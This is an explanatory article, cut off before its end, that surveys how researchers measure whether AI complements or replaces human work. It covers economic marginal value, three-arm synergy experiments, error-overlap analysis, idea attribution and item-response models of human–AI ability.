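# Measuring whether AI complements or replaces human contributions in joint work

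## What it means for AI to complement or replace a person

Human–AI collaboration is work in which a person and an AI system both contribute to one result, such as a diagnosis or a written report. People have long hoped that such pairs would achieve more than either member could alone, an outcome researchers now call "complementarity". *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) traces this idea to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 looked forward to a close partnership between people and computers. Researchers use the term "substitution" when the AI does what the person would have contributed, so that the person adds less or nothing.

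The finished work rarely shows whether AI complemented or replaced the person. A fluent report may come from someone who used a chatbot to sharpen her own argument, or from someone who pasted in the assignment and copied out the answer. Most recent studies concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is trained on a vast body of human writing to predict how likely each continuation of a text is, and it answers a request by producing a likely reply piece by piece.

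Part of the difficulty is the word itself, which covers four separate questions:

- **Marginal value:** does AI make an extra hour of human work worth more?
- **Synergy:** does the pair do better than the better of the two working alone?
- **Idea attribution:** does the output build on the person's ideas?
- **Retained skill:** can the person still do the work without the AI?

One person doing one job with one chatbot can get a "yes" to some of these and a "no" to others.

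### The value of an extra hour

Economists define complements and substitutes most strictly, in terms of marginal product. The marginal product of labor is the output that one more hour of work adds when nothing else changes. Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the marginal product of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on how firms organize themselves, credits the economists Milgrom and Roberts with a general version, in which doing more of one thing raises the returns from doing more of the other.

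Suppose a team produces 40 units in ten hours, and an eleventh hour would add 4. The team then tries two AI tools, and each raises its ten-hour output to 70 units.

| | Output, 10 hours | Output, 11 hours | Value of the extra hour | Average per hour, at 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Tool A | 70 | 76 | 6 | 7 |
| Tool B | 70 | 71 | 1 | 7 |

Tool A complements the team's labor because it raises the value of the extra hour from 4 to 6. Tool B is a substitute because it lowers that value from 4 to 1. A manager who looked only at total output or output per hour could not tell the tools apart. Equitable Growth's blog post *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused* explains that inputs can be substitutes even while the average product of labor rises. The test is the sign of a difference between two differences, here 6 − 4 = +2 for tool A and 1 − 4 = −3 for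 tool B. In calculus, this is the sign of ∂²Y/∂H∂a, where Y is output, H is human hours and a is the amount of AI.

It is tempting to read "substitute" as "able to do the same tasks", but the two come apart. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) contains a model economy that combines ordinary capital (buildings, machines) with a blend of labor and AI. In that model AI raises the marginal product of labor exactly when

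1/σ > s_K/σ_o.

Here σ measures how easily AI can stand in for labor, σ_o measures how easily ordinary capital can stand in for the labor–AI blend, and s_K is ordinary capital's share of output. Suppose σ = 2 (fairly easy replacement), σ_o = 1 and s_K = 0.3. The left side is then 0.5 and the right side 0.3, so an extra hour of labor becomes more valuable with more AI, even though AI can do much of the same work. At σ = 4 the left side drops to 0.25 and AI becomes a substitute. More AI makes labor scarcer within the blend, which raises labor's value, but it also makes the blend more plentiful, which lowers labor's value.

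Whether AI complements or replaces a person also depends on whose hour of work is being valued and what that person brings to it. Acemoglu and his coauthors imagine several AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One directs an untrained worker step by step, so certified mechanics no longer earn a premium for their training. Another suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who can then take on rarer faults. Even the second tool may hurt some of its users, since it lets novices do jobs that once went to veterans. A study of marginal value therefore has to specify whether the human input is hours, training or experience.

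In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this for schooling. They had 1,174 adults in Argentina answer a boss's email about a business problem, and randomly chose who got an AI assistant. The two groups should therefore differ systematically only in their access to AI, so the researchers can attribute a gap in average scores to that access. They graded each answer ten times with an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores text in place of a human coder, and averaged the results. As a check, two students graded a tenth of the answers by hand.

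Without AI, the more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average). With AI, both groups did much better and the gap shrank to 0.139. In terms of marginal value, the AI substituted for something the more educated participants brought to the task. We can't say exactly what, because the assistant was assigned at random but education was not, and people with more schooling differ in other ways too.

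### Beating the better partner

Specialists in human–AI interaction mostly use "complementarity" to mean that a team outperforms both humans alone and AI alone. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) and *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) both use the word this way. An earlier survey of experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), has a better vocabulary. It uses "synergy" to mean that the pair outperforms both partners, and "augmentation" to mean only that the person with AI outperforms the person without it. Using those terms lets "complementarity" keep its economic meaning, which is that the AI makes the human contribution worth more.

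The gap between augmentation and synergy is large in practice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. To combine experiments that scored people differently, they converted each result to an effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. They used Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples. If unaided reports average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, an effect size of 0.5 means that AI-assisted reports average 65.

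On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 (augmentation). In experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair performed worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by an average of 0.35 (a failure of synergy). The claim that "AI improves performance" therefore doesn't establish whether the person improved on the AI.

Synergy is also a purely relative standard. Ferrario and his coauthors point out that an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can meet it while still performing poorly, as long as they do better together than either does alone.

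### Whose ideas, and whose skill

Neither of these comparisons shows who contributed what within the work. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel et al., 2026) opens with two imaginary students. One types every word of an essay, but the AI supplied the central thesis and restructured key paragraphs. The other sets every goal and constraint and has the AI do the typing. Assigning credit by who typed the words would credit the wrong party in both cases.

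Idea attribution means assigning each idea or requirement in joint work to the party that introduced or prompted it. A party makes a direct contribution by explicitly stating or changing a requirement. It has indirect influence when its turn in the conversation leads the other party to state one, as when a user reads a chatbot's draft and realizes that the introduction should be shorter. To find such links automatically, Kim and her coauthors used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, so that similar texts lie close together. They used this closeness to pick out pairs of chat moves and requirements that might be connected, and an LLM judge then decided which were.

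In 638 real conversations, the models accounted for 11 to 26 percent of the goal-shaping, and their share was larger for specific requirements than for overall aims. Whether a report "builds on the person's ideas" can therefore depend on how finely one divides those ideas.

The question of whether a tool improves its user's own skills predates chatbots. In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, distinguished two kinds of thinking tool. He called tools like the abacus complementary because expert users develop a mental abacus and no longer need the physical one. A calculator is "competitive" in his terms because, without it, its users are no better at arithmetic than when they started. John Danaher, writing for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), made the definitions more precise but doubted that two categories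 were enough. He observed that nobody internalizes a notepad and pen, yet they help a person think without doing the thinking.

Danaher's definition of a competitive tool includes users who end up "no better (and possibly worse)" than before, and anyone measuring skill has to distinguish those two outcomes. A student who never learns to write a report has failed to acquire a skill, while an experienced analyst who can no longer write one has lost a skill, which is called skill atrophy. An investigator needs a test from before the AI arrived to tell which has happened.

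Preserving skill can also conflict with raising short-run output. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker whose effort adds to what skill and AI already supply. The worker adds effort only until more is not worth the trouble. If that point is a total of 10 units and skill and AI supply 4, the worker puts in 6. If a better AI raises their joint supply to 7, the worker puts in 3 and output stays the same. If they supply 12, the worker puts in no effort and output rises. In these cases, AI replaces effort without reducing output. But when skill depends on past effort, the model has cases in which a stronger AI leads to lower long-run output than a weaker one would. This is a theoretical possibility under stated conditions, not an observation of any workplace.

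### One analyst, four answers

In a hypothetical case, an analyst writes market reports with a chatbot, and clients who do not know how she works score each report out of 100.

A person working alone on a brief scores 60 after five hours and 64 after six. The chatbot alone, given the same brief, scores 70. Together they score 78 after five hours of the person's work and 79 after six.

The pair has synergy, since 78 is higher than 70. But the chatbot is a substitute in terms of marginal value, because her sixth hour used to add 4 points and now adds 1. Both are true because she spends her early hours phoning customers, which the chatbot cannot do, and her later hours polishing prose that the chatbot has already polished.

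Suppose the chat log contains 20 claims and decisions about structure that made it into the report. She introduced 13 of them, including the main argument. The report builds largely on her ideas, though a careful coder would check how many of the 13 occurred to her only after she read the chatbot's draft.

Six months later the firm takes the chatbot away for a few weeks. The reports she writes in five hours now score 52, while those of colleagues who never used it still score 60, as at the start. Measured by retained skill, the chatbot has been a substitute, and more precisely, her skill has atrophied.

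Whether the chatbot complements her depends on who is asking. A client who wants the best report should keep her working with the chatbot. An employer deciding whether to pay for the sixth hour probably should not. The person responsible for training has a problem that neither the client nor the employer can see in the scores.

### Complement use and substitute use

The same two words also describe habits of using AI. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates how these habits spread through a population. In **complement use**, a person seeks suggestions and guidance from the AI but remains the main producer of the final output. In **substitute use**, the person provides minimal input and relies on the AI to produce most of the output. For an essay, complement use might mean asking for material and a possible structure and then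 writing the text oneself, while substitute use means asking the AI to write the essay.

These terms describe who produces most of the work. They don't answer any of the four questions. The analyst, for example, could write every final sentence herself and still find her sixth hour worth little. Zhong and colleagues themselves expect complement use to replace some human effort. They also expect it to narrow what people write, because suggestions steer them.

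The evidence on the link between habit and skill is mixed. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then tested them without it immediately afterward and a week later. Gains persisted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. (Contractor and Reyes call these uses "augmentation" and "automation", but they use "augmentation" in a different sense from the one above.) The experiment randomized access to AI but not how students used it, so some of the difference may reflect which students chose to use it as a tutor.

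Participants in the Argentine experiment often used AI as a substitute for their own work. Among those who used the assistant, 64 percent of final answers included AI text copied and pasted in full. People with access to AI still did no worse than the others on follow-up questions that everyone answered without help. But those questions came immediately afterward and concerned the same business problem, so they are a weak test of lasting skill.

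The same data allow an exploratory comparison among participants who relied heavily on the assistant. Those who spent longer on the task wrote answers no better than those who hurried, but they scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on the unaided questions. Participants chose how long to spend, so differences in motivation may explain some of that gap. Still, someone who judged the extra time only by the submitted answers would have concluded that it had no benefit.

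### Choosing the question first

Researchers have to decide which question they are asking before they collect anything, because each one needs data that the others do not.

To measure marginal value, experimenters must vary the human input, such as hours or training, and test each level with and without the AI. To measure synergy, they must also have the AI do the same tasks alone, scored the same way. They often skip this step, and only 171 of the 1,955 results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled included a score for the AI alone. Attributing ideas requires the whole conversation, because the final text does not show who suggested what. Measuring retained skill requires testing people without AI before and after a period of using it, and comparing them with a group that worked without AI throughout.

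The most common design compares average scores with and without AI. This measures augmentation. If nobody ran the AI alone, saved the chats or tested people beforehand, no later analysis can make up for the missing data.

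## Comparing the pair with each partner working alone

To find out whether a person and an AI achieve synergy, experimenters need scores from three conditions, called arms: people working unaided, the AI working with nobody correcting it, and people working with the AI's help. All three arms need the same tasks and the same grading, preferably by graders who don't know which arm an answer came from.

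Write P_H, P_A and P_HA for the average scores of the human, the AI and the pair. Then

augmentation = P_HA − P_H

synergy = P_HA − max(P_H, P_A)

where max picks the larger of the two numbers. For measures where lower is better, such as error rates, the signs flip.

### Why the AI needs its own arm

Suppose a study leaves out the AI-alone arm and finds that people score 65 unaided and 78 with the AI. The AI's own score could be almost anything:

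| AI alone | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | +13 | +13 |
| 75 | +13 | +3 |
| 85 | +13 | −7 |

The two-arm study reports +13 in every row. In the last row, though, an employer would get better answers by using the AI's output unchanged. Whether an AI could replace someone depends on how the work turns out without that person, which the study did not test.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) shows how much including an AI-alone arm changes the conclusions of a workplace experiment. The AI alone was right 85 percent of the time, and no worker alone was more accurate. Every worker improved after seeing the AI's recommendations, so comparing workers only with and without AI would have counted them all as successes. The experiment counted a worker as a successful collaborator only if she exceeded 85 percent with the AI's help, which some did. Making workers' reliance on the AI visible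 rather than private reduced the number of these successes by a quarter.

Some tasks have no obvious AI-alone condition, because the person's job is to tell the AI what to make. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) replaced the person with a second AI. One party described a target layout over several turns, and an AI tried to reproduce it. Teams with a human describer ended up further from the target than teams of two AIs, mostly because they got the proportions of individual elements wrong. The comparison is a fair test of how well people convey a design they are given, but it is of little use for work where the design exists only in the person's head, because a second AI would then have nothing to convey.

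### How much the pair leaves unused

Average scores hide which cases each partner gets right. Suppose a person and an AI separately answer the same 100 questions:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 50 | 15 |
| **Human wrong** | 25 | 10 |

On 100 questions, the human alone scores 65 and the AI alone scores 75. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would score 90, missing only the 10 questions that both get wrong. If the pair scores 78, its augmentation is 13 (the gain over the human alone) and its synergy is 3 (the gain over the AI alone). A score of 90 would give a synergy of 15.

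Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They call the share of cases where only the human is right the "opportunity" and the share where only the AI is right the "risk". If the pair always picks the right answer when either partner has it, its accuracy exceeds the better partner's by the smaller of these two shares, which here is min(15, 25) = 15.

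The table also shows how hard synergy is to achieve. On 40 questions, exactly one partner is right. If the person chose between the two answers by flipping a coin, they would get 20 of these right on average and score 70, below the AI. To tie with the AI, they have to choose the right answer on 25 of the 40. The further ahead the AI is, the more of these questions the person has to get right to match it.

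A group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology divides the unused potential more finely. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, start from the errors of the better partner, which is the most that any collaboration could remove. In the example that is the AI's 25 errors. They split these into two parts:

- **Inherent potential** is what the weaker partner could fix with the answer it already has, which is 15 cases here.
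- **Collaborative potential** is what remains even after taking the better answer on every case, which is 10 here. The pair can reach it only by producing an answer that neither had alone.

They illustrate the second part with a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist suspects a malignant tumor, but an AI finds no cancer. Comparing the AI's reading of the scan with the patient's history leads to the right answer, a benign tumor.

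The same method works for numerical estimates. Suppose the AI is better overall, and l_H and l_A are the sizes of the person's and the AI's errors on one case. The case's inherent potential is max(0, l_A − l_H), and its collaborative potential is min(l_H, l_A). For example, if the AI values a house $40,000 too high and the person values it $15,000 too low, the inherent potential is $25,000 and the collaborative potential is $15,000. Averaging the two estimates gives an error of $12,500, which is smaller than either partner's, so the pair has used all of the inherent potential and $2,500 of the collaborative potential.

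What the pair actually achieves, Hemmer and his coauthors call the effect, and they split it in the same way. This matters because a net gain of 3 can come about very differently:

| Who was right alone | Cases | Pair 1 gets right | Pair 2 gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the human | 15 | 3 | 8 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **78** | **78** |

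Pair 1 has an inherent effect of 3 and a collaborative effect of 0. Pair 2 has an inherent effect of 8 but a collaborative effect of −5, because it solved one case that neither partner solved alone and got six wrong that the AI had right. The two people need different advice, which the averages alone would not show. The person in pair 1 hardly ever intervenes and should probably do so more. The person in pair 2 intervenes a lot and needs help recognizing when the AI is correct.

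Hemmer and his coauthors trace the potential to differences in the partners' information and in their abilities to process the same information. They tested the first with house prices, giving people a photograph that the AI did not have, and the second with image classification. Both kinds of difference raised the inherent potential, and pairs achieved synergy in both experiments. Someone designing a collaboration can therefore ask beforehand whether the person will know or notice anything that the AI won't. If not, a better interface is unlikely to help.

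### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard reference point for this comparison. The meta-analysis includes only experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, pairs did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

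The average conceals a sharp split. When the human alone was better than the AI, pairs beat both partners (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, pairs fell well short of it (g = −0.54). One study in the collection used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy for three different tasks, two of which came out in opposite ways:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
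|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The experiments were not designed to test this hypothesis.

Results also varied by type of task. Pairs showed a loss on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and an apparent gain when creating open-ended content (g = 0.19). The estimated gain is based on 34 effect sizes and could easily be zero, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. About 85 percent of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, so the overall average mostly describes people choosing among options after seeing an algorithm's suggestion.

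Part of a measured shortfall can also be a statistical artifact, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate the better partner's true performance. If human and AI both truly score 70, and each measured average has an independent standard error of 3 points, the higher of the two will average about 71.7. A pair that also truly scores 70 will then appear to have synergy of −1.7. The bias disappears when one partner is clearly better. When the partners' scores are close, researchers should report the pair's difference from each partner separately and claim synergy only if both differences are reliably positive.

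#### Did people have a chance to learn?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded how each experiment was run in the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. The typical participant came for one session, had no practice, worked through about 30 cases and never found out which answers were correct. Those conditions make it hard to learn when to trust an adviser.

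Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions that gave outcome feedback, meaning that participants saw the right answer after each case. Synergy was somewhat higher in those (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its suggestions:

| With AI explanations | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
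|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Plausibly, explanations persuade people whether or not the AI is right, and people learn from feedback which explanations to believe. This would also account for the 2024 finding that explanations made no difference on average. But the bottom row has only 24 effect sizes, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues ask for experiments that vary feedback directly, which anyone planning a three-arm study could easily add.

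#### Newer models

The 2024 figures also come mostly from older technology, classifiers that predate today's leading language models (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). Results may have been improving, since the 2024 meta-analysis showed no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022–23 (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

The earlier hint did not hold up in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update, which used almost entirely different studies, all of generative AI. Pairs again did worse than the better partner working alone, though leaving out unusual experiments shrank the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. Pairs compared more favorably with the better partner when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which only three of the 106 earlier experiments had tried. This deserves further study, but the comparison is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the task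 may have had other things in common that explain the difference.

### When both partners miss the same cases

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for synergy by having people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer the same questions separately. For each question, a program then chose which answer to use based on how confident the person and the model each were. They assembled 1,886 questions on subjects ranging from graduate-level science to detecting deception, and set aside one easy set on which the model scored 98 percent.

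The human raters' majority answer was right on 49.9 percent of the 952 test questions, and the AI was right on 68.9 percent. The best combination of the two reached 69.3 percent, but the study was far too small to distinguish that 0.4-point gain over the AI alone from chance.

The humans were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, so even choosing perfectly between their answers could have added only about 9 points to the AI's accuracy. The program also couldn't identify those questions, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On deception detection, the AI's confidence carried no information about whether it was right.

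Xu and her coauthors also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on questions where the AI was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's 37.7 percent, a difference of less than one question out of 122. Most of the improvement came on questions where the AI's answer was right. Where it was wrong, people improved by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

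The follow-up by Shi and colleagues used 3,957 items related to overseeing AI systems, such as judging whether an agent's plan is safe. This time the partners were closely matched, with human committees right on 62.5 percent of items and the AI on 65.3 percent. Only the humans were right on 12.7 percent of items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either partner had it would give 78.0 percent accuracy. But across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and partners, the best rule for choosing between the answers scored an average of 0.3 points below the better partner.

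Assistance made the raters less useful as a check on the AI. When they saw several candidate answers from the AI, their overall accuracy barely changed (61.7 percent, against 62.5 unaided), but on the items the AI had got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. The researchers did not design this comparison to establish cause, but the drop is large enough to justify an experiment that does. The human-alone arm has to consist of people who haven't seen the AI's answers, because people who have seen them tend to make the AI's mistakes.

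Overlapping errors cause trouble even for a perfectly rational person. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who must make an estimate without knowing exactly how good the AI is. If her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, and the AI has at least some known minimum of skill, she can follow a cautious rule that is sure to help: move her estimate slightly toward whatever the AI says that she couldn't have predicted from her own view. If the errors tend to go the same way, a rule of this kind is guaranteed to help only when

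γ < δ × n.

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors (how strongly they move together), δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth, and n is the share of variation in her own signal that is noise. With δ = 0.4 and n = 0.5, she can tolerate a γ of up to 0.2. If she is more skilled and n is only 0.2, the limit falls to 0.08. So the better the person, the less overlap she can afford before the AI's advice stops being a safe bet. (This guarantees augmentation only, since the comparison is with the person alone.)

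Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated in data from forecasting and social science. Prompting the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably eliminate it.

### Exact conditions for synergy

It is possible to say precisely what a pair must do to beat both partners. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases by whether the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right, which gives eight patterns. Two of them never affect the comparison, because all three answers were right or all three wrong. The other six do:

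| | Human alone | AI alone | Final answer | Pair 2 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | right | wrong | right | 8 |
| b | wrong | right | wrong | 6 |
| c | wrong | right | right | 19 |
| d | right | wrong | wrong | 7 |
| e | wrong | wrong | right | 1 |
| f | right | right | wrong | 0 |

Counting right answers and canceling the patterns that appear on both sides gives

pair − AI = (a − b) + (e − f)

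pair − human = (c − d) + (e − f).

Synergy exists exactly when both are positive. For pair 2 they are 2 + 1 = 3 and 12 + 1 = 13, as before.

If the pair always accepts an answer on which human and AI agree, e and f are zero and the conditions simplify. The pair then needs a > b, meaning that when the final answer sides with the human against the AI, the human is usually right. Campagner and his coauthors call this human correction. The pair also needs c > d, or algorithmic correction, which is the same requirement for siding with the AI. If the AI is the better partner overall, human correction guarantees algorithmic correction, so only the first needs checking.

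They applied this to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. Five of the seven used simulated AI systems.

| Task | Clinician | AI | Together | Sided with self, rightly (a) | Sided with self, wrongly (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
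| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Pairs achieved synergy in the last three cases, the only ones where clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI. In the first four, the AI was more accurate and human correction failed.

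By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, clinicians in those four datasets kept their correct answer about 85 to 91 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right and the clinicians were wrong, they switched to its answer in only 16 to 41 percent of cases. This suggests that the failure came from trusting the AI too little. The researchers instead call it a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it.

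This may also help explain the split in the 2024 meta-analysis. In nearly all of those experiments, people made the final decision, and a person who mostly keeps her own answers ends up near her own score. If she is the better partner, that score is the benchmark and every good switch is a gain, but if the AI is better, she starts below the benchmark. The procedure may also have made the clinicians more stubborn, because they had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's.

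### Choices that change the answer

Whether a pair shows synergy depends partly on which AI it is compared with and how that AI is set up, including its instructions and whether it can search the web. A weak setup makes the pair look better. Xu and her coauthors took the AI's most common answer over 20 attempts, which is a tougher standard than the single reply a chatbot user sees. Shi and her coauthors let the standalone models search the web on two sets of factual questions but did not let the models assisting the raters do so, which put the assisted raters at a disadvantage on those questions. The fairest AI-alone arm uses the same model and tools as the pair. If the people who will use the results have access to a better system, the study should test that system alone too.

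The "human alone" benchmark depends just as much on how it is defined. In the data from Xu and her coauthors, individual raters scored 43.5 percent and the majority answer scored 49.9 percent, so a pair scoring 47 percent would beat the individual benchmark but not the majority one. Their participants were members of the public, who got 44 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions even by majority vote. Specialists might have found many more of the AI's mistakes. A hospital needs results from clinicians like its own, working under the same time limits.

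Shi and her coauthors chose tasks where a screening model scored below 70 percent, because a near-perfect partner leaves nothing to add. That makes sense for studying how collaboration works, but the 12.7 percent opportunity is therefore not an estimate for ordinary work.

If people working with the AI spend twice as long on each case as people working alone, some of the gain may come from the extra time. A second look can change a person's answer even without AI. When a study uses each person's first answer as the human-alone result, researchers can check for this by having another group reconsider their answers unaided.

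Finally, the AI-alone benchmark changes as models improve. Suppose that a new model in the 100-question example correctly answers 10 of the 15 questions that only the human had right, and 5 of the 10 that both had wrong. It scores 90, leaving 5 questions that only the human gets right. The old pair's score of 78, which showed synergy of 3 points, is 12 points below the new model's score alone. A pair using the new model might do better than 78, but choosing between the partners' answers could add at most 5 points to the model's 90.

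*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models synergy as possible only within a window where the AI is good enough to help but not so good that bypassing the person would be better. The window narrows as the two partners' information overlaps more.

Researchers can prepare for this by saving each person's unaided answer to every case. When a new model comes out, they can run it on the same cases and recompute the opportunity in an afternoon. Only the pair's arm needs new participants, and researchers may decide to skip it if the opportunity has shrunk to almost nothing.

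### Is synergy the right standard?

In the epistemology paper introduced earlier, Ferrario and colleagues accept that synergy is worth measuring, but deny that it can serve as the gold standard for collaboration. One reason is that it is known only after the fact. A doctor deciding whether to trust the AI about a patient can't compute synergy, because that requires the correct diagnosis, which she doesn't have yet. Another is that the usual definition is yes-or-no. A pair that barely beats the better partner counts the same as one that halves that partner's errors, however much work either result took. A good average can also hide a group of patients for whom the pair does worse.

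They propose treating past synergy as evidence that a way of working is reliable. A patient or a judge has reason to accept a result from a process that usually gets such things right, and a record of synergy is one sign of such a process. Other signs are that the process meets the standards of its field, and that the institution trains its people and monitors errors. Synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. In their example, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree, and extra rounds of comparison improve accuracy only slightly while delaying court cases. The lab's work can be highly reliable without those extra rounds.

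To bring in size and cost, they define the gross gain Δ as the better partner's error minus the pair's error, and the net gain as

Δ − λc,

where c is the cost of working together and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution will accept. In the 100-question example, Δ is 3 errors avoided. If the person spends two minutes on each question, c is 200 minutes, so each avoided error costs about 67 minutes. An institution that is willing to spend two hours per avoided error should keep the pair. One that will spend only an hour should use the AI alone. Ferrario and his coauthors want researchers to publish λ along with the result, and to report how large the gain was and whether it lasted through changes to the AI.

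These are good rules for reporting, and they address the yes-or-no complaint, as the measures of Hemmer and his coauthors already did. The complaint about timing applies to every measure of accuracy, including that of the AI alone, and the best anyone can do is keep measuring. But reliability can't be used to detect replacement. Ferrario and his coauthors themselves consider a person who simply defers to an AI that never errs, and they conclude that the pair can count as reliable even though the person adds nothing to its answers.

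## Separating joint gains from copied AI answers

A person who submits the AI's answers unchanged gets the same score as the AI. If that score is higher than she would get alone, the result counts as augmentation even though she added nothing.

Copying is common in experiments. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer multiple-choice questions on math, physics and moral reasoning with a chatbot's help. In 34 percent of conversations, the person restated the question almost exactly, the AI answered, and the person submitted that answer. In a pilot, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one 66 times, and 63 of the new answers matched the AI's. But a matching answer may involve some judgment, since a person can accept the AI's good answers and reject its bad ones.

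Researchers have used two statistical methods to try to identify the source of a gain, not just its size. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used item response theory to estimate how good each person is at working with an AI, separately from how good they are alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, used partial information decomposition, which measures how much of the outcome depends on both partners at once. Both methods concern synergy, the second of the four senses of complementarity.

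### Estimating two abilities for each person

A raw score depends on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the questions. If Ana gets 6 of 9 hard questions right and Ben gets 7 of 9 easy ones, Ana may well be more able. Item response theory estimates ability and difficulty together, using how everyone did on each question and which questions each person got right.

Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities. In simplified form, the model is

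P(right alone) = logistic(θ − b)

P(right with AI) = logistic(κ − b)

where θ is the person's solo ability, κ is their ability when working with the AI, and b is the question's difficulty. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, so that someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. On a question with b = 1, three people might look like this:

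| | θ | κ | Right alone | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 50% | 73% |

Ana and Ben do equally well alone, but Ana improves far more with the AI. Carla does better than Ana when both work alone, but not when both use the AI.

A program fits such a model by searching for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. Riedl and Weidmann used a Bayesian version, which pulls estimates based on few answers toward the group average. The researchers then have to check that the model needs two abilities per person. A simpler model gives each person one ability and everyone the same boost from the AI. If that model predicts answers left out of the fitting just as well, κ is unnecessary.

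Riedl and Weidmann applied their model to data from 667 people and found that the two abilities differ. Predictive success is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigned to the answers people chose. Riedl and Rosas report a difference of 50.9 in favor of separate abilities, with a standard error of 10.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference is spread over thousands of answers, though, so each prediction improves only slightly. Letting a person's κ vary with question difficulty did not improve predictions.

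#### How large was the gain?

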